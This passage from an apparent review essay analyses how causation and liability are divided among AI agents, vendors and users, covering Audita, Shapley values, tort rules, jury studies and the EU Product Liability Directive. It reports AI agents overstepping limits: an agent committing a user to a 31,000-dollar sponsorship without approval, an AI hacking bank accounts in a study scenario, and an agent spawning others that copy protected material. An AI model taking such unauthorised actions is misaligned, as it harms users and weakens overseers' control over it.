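Part of the gap also comes from the duty check, which another method could use too. In the benchmark's design for two sufficient commands, each of two planners sends a sufficient command, a dispatcher passes both on, and a robot carries them out. The answer key assigns 1/2 to each planner and leaves out the dispatcher and the robot, which only relayed or obeyed. The Shapley value gives each planner 1/12 and the other two 5/12 each. Removing the dispatcher and the robot from that result and rescaling the rest would give each planner 1/2, as in the answer key.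 The published comparison doesn't include a Shapley value with the same duty check, so it can't show how much Audita's causal test contributes.

The mix of accidents is also artificial. None of the 42 accident records describes an overdetermined harm, and only one describes an error passed along a chain. The researchers took overdetermination from the legal and philosophical literature, and included chains because AI agents delegate often. Both choices are reasonable for testing a method's range, but the averages don't predict how often the method would be right in a real factory. Nobody has yet reported a test of Audita on physical robots or on a company's working systems.

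### Whether the breach itself mattered

Audita calls an agent culpable if it broke a duty and its conduct has a positive causal grade. Both conditions can hold even if the breach didn't cause the harm.

Suppose the payment software needs C's explicit approval, and the fraudster's invoice is a forgery that no checker could have spotted. C must write a log entry before each approval, but it approves this payment without writing one. Without the approval, the company would have kept its money, so C's grade is 1. C also broke a duty, so it is culpable by Audita's definition. But writing the log entry would not have prevented the loss. Similarly, the hospital that sent Mr Barnett home breached its duty, but the breach was not a but-for cause of his death.

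The duty-compliant baseline avoids this mistake by changing only the wrongful part of the conduct:

effect of the breach = loss given what the agent did − loss given what its duties required.

The missing log entry has an effect of $90,000 − $90,000 = 0. Datta and colleagues would also clear C as a harmless deviant, because C contributed to the loss by giving an approval that a compliant C would have given too.

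Audita falls short of the duty-compliant baseline because a duty in its register is a rule that classifies conduct as compliant or not, and it need not specify what the agent should have done instead. In the simulated factory, the researchers tested commands by deleting them, which is close to a removal baseline. For missing halts, they had a proper replacement, because they could run an approved supervisor policy on the recorded sensor readings and insert the halt it would have sent.

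Choosing a replacement action is harder when the duty allows several. If C may either reject a suspicious payment or refer it to an employee who catches 70% of frauds, the effect of its breach is $90,000 compared with rejecting the payment and $63,000 compared with referring it. An operator can settle the choice in advance by recording a default action along with the rule.

When one agent's faulty behaviour is replaced with correct behaviour, the counterfactual must also include how the other agents would have reacted. Datta and colleagues report that an early method for blaming components replaced the faulty part of one component's record with correct behaviour but didn't fully capture how the others would have reacted. Other researchers found a case in which the method missed some of the causes, and its designers later revised it.

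### Omissions and the register

Breach and causal involvement are hard to separate for omissions. In the original payment case, the software pays unless C objects, so deleting C's approval changes nothing. C can get a causal grade only for failing to reject the payment, and Audita includes that failure only if the register required a rejection. Removing the duty from the register would therefore remove both C's breach and its causal role.

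Other theories have the same difficulty. Halpern and Hitchcock note that the death of the unwatered flowers depends on the hot weather and the neighbour's inaction in the same way. Yet some philosophers count only the weather as a cause. People can agree about what would have happened under every alternative and still disagree about whether an omission caused the harm. An investigator who reports that C's omission was a cause should therefore also report the duty that made it count as one.

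### Who writes the duties

Changing the duties can reverse a verdict even when the causal findings stay the same. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the registered standard, the causal grades didn't change, but the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that every verdict must be reported with the standard used to reach it.

The figure depends on the standards compared, so it doesn't measure how often real investigators would disagree. But it shows how much power whoever writes the register has. C's vendor, for example, could clear C by registering only the duty to compare two account numbers.

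A register can't settle what the law requires. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes recorded mandates for AI systems, accepts that a document drafted by a defendant doesn't fix what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Courts also define a breach differently from a rule that software can check. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies a formula by the American judge Learned Hand to AI systems. Under this formula, someone is careless if

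B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is its size. Suppose one in 1,000 invoices with new bank details is fraudulent, and each fraud costs $90,000. The expected loss is $90 per invoice. If a $15 phone call to the supplier would expose every such fraud, the company is careless not to make it, whatever its register says. A $200 investigation would cost more than it saved.

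*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for AI developers, under which a system's design must enforce the norms by which people plan and act together. On this view, a single request for permission at installation does little once the agent has been acting alone for some time. A payment agent could obey every registered duty and still fail this standard because its developer never built in a way to consult the user.

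Duties written beforehand will also have gaps. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the specification of a modern AI system effectively changes with each user request. An agent can't breach a duty that nobody registered, so in a new situation Audita may identify many causes of a loss but no agent in breach. Writing the missing duty after the loss would bring back the danger of hindsight. It would be better to improve the register for the next incident and, for this one, ask whether the people who wrote the register should have foreseen the gap.

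### Honest errors

An agent can follow every rule, reason consistently and still be wrong, as happened when B reported the altered file. Du and Chen prove that no auditor working only from the record can both protect such agents and catch every harmful mistake.

The proof concerns standards that judge an agent by its own messages and the information it had received. Such a standard is sound if it never finds a breach by an agent that followed its duties, and complete if it finds a breach whenever an agent's wrong output caused the harm. B followed its duties when it sent the confirmation, but the confirmation was wrong and helped to cause the loss. Soundness therefore rules out finding B in breach and completeness requires it, so no such standard can be both sound and complete.

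A second part of the proof shows why better auditing software wouldn't close the gap. If a standard could fault wrong outputs and pass correct ones from the record alone, anyone could use it to check whether an output was correct. In the payment case, it would identify every fraudulent account from the papers in front of C, and the company could use it in place of C.

The treatment of honest errors also explains why Audita did slightly better on the arithmetic test when it wasn't given the correct answers. The version with the answers blamed solvers for honest mistakes, which the researchers' definition of responsibility excuses. That version would have scored higher on a benchmark that counted every harmful wrong answer as a fault.

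Excusing honest errors is consistent with negligence law, which doesn't hold careful people liable for every bad result. It suits engineers less well, because an agent that keeps making honest errors still needs repair. It could also excuse a badly built agent if an investigator considered only the agent's own duties. For example, a lookup agent that always relies on its file may never break a rule, even though its developer may have been careless in giving it a file that outsiders could alter.

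### What the record and the reruns leave out

Audita's findings are exact only if the investigator can reproduce the original run. The investigator needs the same model, settings, software and random choices, and must do the reruns one at a time, because processing several together can slightly change a model's calculations. Many companies use models on a provider's servers, where they can't control all of these conditions.

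Reruns may agree with each other and still differ from the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes a test on 24 saved states of a simulated system whose tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each saved state always behaved identically, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The task's final results never differed, so an investigator who compared only those would have missed the problem. The safest check is to rerun the incident with nothing changed and compare every step with the original record before testing any correction.

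Agents can also influence each other in ways that leave no message. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between agents off the record, Audita could no longer detect about 16% of the responsibility. Audita didn't shift that responsibility to innocent agents in any of 1,200 tests, but an agent it clears may still have contributed through an unrecorded channel.

The search for causes also slows as more messages interact, from about one second with eight messages to about a minute with 14. Audita loses most of its advantage where no rerun is possible. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a version that could only read the text identified the responsible agent in 40.8% of failures, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the three kinds of language-model judge.

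## From causation to shares of legal liability

An audit like Du and Chen's ends with a list of agents that broke a duty and contributed to the loss. The company that lost $90,000 still needs to know which firms owe it money, how much each owes, and who bears the share of a firm that can't pay.

Suppose the company bought A, B and C from different vendors and can sue all three for negligence. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to C's vendor and 20% each to A's and B's. It assigns the other 10% to the company, because nobody there phoned the supplier to ask about the new bank details. C's vendor is insolvent and can pay nothing.

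### One loss under different rules

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, set out the main American rules. Under comparative negligence, the company's own fault reduces its claim by 10%, to $81,000. Under contributory negligence, an older rule that a few states keep, any fault by the company defeats its claim.

Other rules govern what each vendor owes. Under several liability, a vendor owes only its own percentage, so A's and B's vendors pay $18,000 each and nobody pays C's $45,000. Under joint and several liability, the company can collect the full $81,000 from any vendor at fault. If it collects everything from A's vendor, that vendor can seek contribution from B's vendor, which owes its own $18,000 plus half of C's unpaid $45,000.

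Some jurisdictions spread an insolvent party's share over everyone at fault, including the claimant. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law, does this in proportion to fault. Under that rule, the company takes on a fifth of C's $45,000, and A's and B's vendors take on two-fifths each.

| Rule | Company bears | A's vendor pays | B's vendor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $54,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
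| Joint and several, with vendors covering C's share | $9,000 | $40,500 | $40,500 |
| Joint and several, with C's share spread over everyone | $18,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $90,000 | 0 | 0 |

Many states use thresholds as a compromise. In some, only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault is liable for the whole amount, and no vendor reaches that level here. If the jury had put C's share at 51%, C's vendor would have owed everything, but that would not help the company when that vendor is insolvent. Other states bar a claimant from recovering damages if the claimant's own share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%.

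When liability depends on a threshold, it matters who counts as one party. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If one vendor had supplied both A and C, and a court treated agents like employees, the vendor's combined 70% share would also pass the threshold.

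### Why causal scores are not damages

The percentages in these calculations are percentages of fault, and no causal score can supply them. Suppose A's vendor had ignored months of complaints about false confirmations, while B's vendor had designed and tested its agent with reasonable care. B's vendor would owe nothing in negligence, even though A and B have the same degree of responsibility and the same Shapley value.

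French law explicitly distinguishes fault from causal role when dividing damages, as Bruno Deffains explains in his foreword to a 2022 reissue of Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016). If any party was at fault, the parties share the damages according to both the gravity of their faults and their causal roles. If none was at fault, they share according to causal role alone, or equally if nobody can assess the roles. A causal score therefore comes closest to a share of damages when several parties are liable without fault.

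Courts sometimes have to divide a loss without knowing who caused it. Suppose only one lookup agent confirmed the account, the log doesn't show which, and A handles 80% of the company's lookups. Ignoring C, if the two lookup vendors split the $90,000 equally, the innocent vendor always pays $45,000. If they split it 80 to 20, the innocent vendor pays $18,000 when A was responsible and $72,000 when B was, for an average of $28,800.

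American courts have used a similar rule when the maker of a harmful product could not be identified, dividing liability among manufacturers by market share. Deffains accepts that such a rule reduces the court's error but doubts that it does much to prevent harm.

### How people assign fault to AI

Juries don't calculate fault from a formula, so their decisions can depend on how people judge an AI's part in causing harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people read about an AI that hacked bank accounts. When the user had only asked it to make money, 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 on average and the user's at 42.

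In a second study, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking blamed the user much more than the AI (87 versus 47). But their estimates of how likely the theft would have been without the user and without the AI did not differ significantly, so their blame evidently didn't follow from a removal baseline.

A court can't make an AI pay, so Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign blame when they can no longer blame the AI. Each of 199 Americans read two of four stories, which were about a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The participants first divided the fault among the AI, its user, the company that deployed it and the victim. After learning that an AI can't legally be at fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

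Of the 190 participants who passed a reading check on both stories, 36% had assigned some fault to the AI at least once. Three people who gave the same first answer for the leaked manuscript then reassigned the fault in different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First person's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
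| Second person's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third person's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first person moved all the AI's fault to the deployer. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion, and the third moved fault towards the victim and the user. On a $100,000 loss under comparative negligence, the third person's change would reduce the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

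Nguyen and colleagues call a shift of blame towards the victim or user "blame leakage". It occurred in 71 of 97 answers (73%) if the deployer should absorb all the AI's fault, but in 26 of 95 (27%) if proportional scaling is acceptable. The lower figure is stronger evidence of a bias against victims and users, because the higher one also counts people who kept everyone's relative shares the same.

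In the last stage, the researchers explained the rules on damages and showed each participant a live calculation of who would pay. One group learned only rules under which payments change gradually. The others learned a rule with a threshold, and the researchers checked whether these participants moved their percentages across it to help the victim.

Answers crossed the relevant threshold in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that hadn't heard of the threshold. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together they raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

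Nobody who did cross mentioned the money. One person cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the right to compensation, and repeated the same reasons. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51% by assuming that the deployer had promised to keep the data safe, which the story never said.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make negligent deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to reach a rich company. The evidence is fairly thin. Participants didn't know which parties could afford to pay, so they had less reason to look for a rich defendant. For the rule with a 51% threshold, the data are compatible with anything from a small drop to a rise of 15 points. Eli Best and John Donohue's older study of real verdicts found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault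 above 50% in states where that would end the claim.

The proposal also wouldn't help a victim who is assigned the AI's fault, because it protects only the compensation left after the victim's own share is deducted. Leakage went to the victim alone in 23 of the 97 answers.

### The Shapley value in tort economics

Some economists want to give courts a more systematic method. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) applies cooperative game theory to harms with several wrongdoers. The value of a coalition is its potential damage, the loss its members would have caused without the other wrongdoers.

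Their method suits injuries that follow one another, such as when a surgeon worsens a road accident victim's injuries. Suppose a lookup agent's mistake lets a fraudster take $30,000 on Monday. A monitoring agent should notice that evening but doesn't, and the fraudster takes another $60,000 on Tuesday. The lookup agent's potential damage is $30,000. The monitoring agent's is zero, because without the first mistake there would have been no fraud to miss. Together they cause $90,000.

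The Shapley value assigns $60,000 to the lookup agent and $30,000 to the monitoring agent. The lookup agent bears all of Monday's loss, and the two share Tuesday's equally. For a longer chain, let dᵢ be the loss that agent i adds. Everyone up to and including agent i shares that loss equally, so in a chain of n agents

agent i's share = dᵢ/i + dᵢ₊₁/(i + 1) + … + dₙ/n.

Dehez and Ferey also define which judgments are acceptable. A group can object if it has to pay more than the loss it added to what the others would have caused without it. The monitoring agent's vendor can therefore object to paying more than $60,000. At one extreme of the acceptable range, each vendor pays for the loss its own agent added. At the other, the first vendor pays for everything that followed from its agent's mistake.

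Between the extremes, a court can use the weighted Shapley value to weigh fault. If the monitoring agent's vendor was twice as careless as the lookup agent's vendor, it pays two-thirds of Tuesday's loss, or $40,000, and the lookup agent's vendor pays $50,000. Ferey and Dehez argue that this matches the two steps in the third *Restatement of Torts*, which divides damages first by causation where possible and then by responsibility.

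The method still needs a baseline. Potential damage makes sense here only if "without the surgeon" means that the surgeon operated with reasonable care. If it meant that the patient had no surgeon at all, the original injury might have killed him, and even a careless operation could then count as a benefit. Dehez and Ferey's weights for fault apply only after the baseline is chosen and can't replace that choice.

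### Where the Shapley approach runs into trouble

The standard of acceptable judgments fails when causes duplicate each other. In the original payment case, B and C would have caused the whole loss without A, so A's vendor can object to paying anything. B's vendor can object for the same reason. The only acceptable judgment makes C's vendor pay the full $90,000. With no checker, no judgment is acceptable, because A's and B's vendors can each object to any payment but one of them has to pay.

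Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, argue that someone who wasn't necessary for a harm may still have contributed to it. They recommend the Shapley value as a benchmark for contribution claims after one wrongdoer has paid the victim. If C's vendor had paid the full $90,000, it could claim $15,000 from each of the other two vendors, A's and B's. This division is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that nobody should have grounds to object.

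Adding weights for fault causes a more serious problem. Suppose B's and C's vendors were equally careless and A's was more careless. The weighted Shapley value then divides the loss as follows.

| How careless A's vendor was, compared with each of the others | A's vendor | B's vendor | C's vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | $15,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Twice as careless | $15,000 | $22,500 | $52,500 |
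| Ten times as careless | $6,818 | $37,500 | $45,682 |

The weighted value makes an agent with a higher weight more likely to switch last. In a chain of injuries, the last agent to switch completes the harm, so the agent with the higher weight tends to pay more. In the payment case, A usually switches after B has already confirmed the account, so A's switch adds nothing, and A pays the least despite being the worst offender. A court that wants to punish carelessness in a case like this should use causation only to decide who is liable, and then divide the loss directly by fault.

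Other rules from game theory divide liability differently. *Tort law and the Nucleolus* (Oishi, 2019) studies the nucleolus, a rule that makes the group with the strongest objection as satisfied as possible. If three agents act in sequence and each adds $30,000 to the loss, the Shapley value assigns them $55,000, $25,000 and $10,000, while the nucleolus assigns them $52,500, $22,500 and $15,000.

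Supporters of the Shapley value justify it by the axioms it satisfies. Napel and Welter (2017), in *Responsibility Based Allocation of cartel damages*, call it the "unique best way" for members of a cartel to share the compensation they owe. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* defends one of the axioms by arguing that a firm's share shouldn't depend on whether a court handles several losses separately or together. As with agents, though, the axioms don't determine the value of each coalition.

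There are also doubts about the whole project. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that they care more about fairness than incentives, while most economists who study tort law ask which rule would best prevent accidents. They also quote the French lawyer Boris Starck, who wrote in 1970 that no conceivable criterion could measure the causal influence of several factors. Starck's view is too pessimistic for software, because engineers can rerun a system with one part changed. However, a rerun can't measure how careless a vendor was.

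### Proposals for AI agents

Legislators have begun to address these questions for AI. California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely because the system acted autonomously. A 2026 Colorado law divides liability for certain automated discrimination between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Neither law specifies what the AI should have done instead.

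*Acting with AI* proposes searching the log for the point where the agent departed from what the user had authorized. In one of its cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000.

A court would ask whether a human set the overall goal, whether a logged chain of smaller goals connects that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step was within the agent's permissions. It would also ask whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as a large or irreversible payment, without asking for confirmation. In the Davos case, the sponsorship was a means to the user's goal, but he never had a chance to approve it. The developer or deployer may therefore be liable for letting the agent commit to it without a spending limit or a request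 for approval.

The natural counterfactual under this approach is a run in which the agent stops and asks for approval. Heyneman would presumably have refused. In the payment case, a court would ask whether an employee would have spotted the fraud if the software had requested approval before paying. If employees approve 95 such requests in 100 without reading them, the missing request probably made no difference. The paper concedes that people may get used to confirmation requests. It also recommends holding missing logs against whoever controlled the logging, which would discourage vendors from keeping poor records.

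*Operational Agency* compares the system with a reasonable alternative design. In its example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a market report, and CreatorBot launches other agents that reproduce protected material. A court would draw a graph of the people, companies and agents involved and label each link heavy, moderate or light. The label depends on the goals someone gave the system, the risks it could predict and the safeguards it had.

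The developer's link is heavy if it relied on a simple list of blocked sites when a much better filter was available. An ordinary user's link is light, but it becomes heavy if the user tells CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access controls.

The labels describe culpability, and the paper leaves factual causation to existing law. A court would still have to decide whether the better filter would have stopped the copying. C's vendor might receive a heavy label for ignoring warnings for months, even though a properly designed checker might have approved the same forged invoice. The labels also don't convert into percentages, so liability between two heavy links could be split equally or very unequally.

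For the same $90,000 loss, a court following *Acting with AI* would therefore imagine an employee reviewing the payment, while one following *Operational Agency* would imagine a better checker. If the employee misses most frauds and the better checker catches most of them, the two courts would reach opposite findings on causation.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Nguyen and colleagues note that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

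The Directive would not help the company in the payment case, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury or the loss of private property. It could apply to the worker in the earlier example who was in the path of a robot arm because a supervising agent never sent the order to halt.

An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But under Article 10, a court must presume the link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

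The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. If the worker proved that the supervising agent was defective, the manufacturer would have to show that even an agent without a defect would have given the order too late. The comparison is still with a product that has no defect, but the manufacturer has to prove what would have happened. This helps claimants considerably, because the manufacturer is usually the one who can rerun the system.

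The presumptions don't resolve overdetermination. If two defective agents each sent a command that was enough to injure the worker, each manufacturer could prove that the other's defect would have caused the injury anyway. National courts would then have to decide whether to use something like the NESS test. The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules by legal scholars, would count both defects as causes.

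When several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. Under Article 13, the involvement of a third party, such as a hacker, in causing the damage doesn't reduce what a company owes the victim. The companies can argue about their shares later, so the victim doesn't have to wait for an agreed method of dividing blame.

### A theorem about complete shares

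Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some groups of humans and AI agents, no legitimate division of responsibility exists. They place four requirements on such a division:

- Attributability: only those whose conduct affected the outcome bear responsibility.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given that party's own action and knowledge.
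- Non-vacuity: at least one party has more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop, such as a physician who reviews an AI's recommendations and sends new diagnoses back to it. For each AI in the loop, the researchers multiply two measures of autonomy, both between 0 and 1. One is how often the AI acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are from the supervisor's. They argue that if Λ is the lowest product in the loop, nobody in the loop can foresee the group's joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ.

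With n parties in the loop, the foreseeability requirement limits the shares to a total of n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, so the two conflict when

Λ > 1 − 1/n.

In their example of a trading system, the smallest loop has three members and Λ is 0.7. The shares can total at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which leaves at least 10% of the responsibility unassigned. The researchers conclude that better audits can't close the gap unless they also make the agents less autonomous. They claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold or without a loop.

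That claim is wrong, because the requirements conflict in much simpler cases. Suppose a man driving alone takes a bend too fast, with a 1% chance of hitting a wall, and he hits it. The foreseeability requirement limits his share to 0.01, while completeness requires it to be 1. No division meets both requirements, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. The proof avoids this result by assuming that the parties' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. The tests on 3,000 artificial groups don't check that assumption, because they calculate the gap from the same formula.

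Negligence law has no such limit. Liability depends on whether a reasonable person would have guarded against the risk, and a careless driver who creates a 1% risk can be liable for all the damage. The foreseeability requirement therefore wrongly ties how much of a harm someone should answer for to how likely the harm was.

Completeness is also a choice. Tibebu and Shemtaga support it partly with the NESS test, which they say divides up all causal responsibility. But NESS identifies causes without giving them shares, and Chockler and Halpern's degrees need not add up to 1. Requiring a lower total only moves the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the conflict disappears if the group's joint effect on the outcome is enough for responsibility, and they leave group-based methods, including the Shapley value, to later work.

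They also cite joint and several liability as evidence that the law rejects incomplete shares. Under that rule, however, each defendant can owe the victim the whole amount, so the company in the payment case could collect its $81,000 from A's vendor before anyone had settled what B's and C's vendors should contribute.
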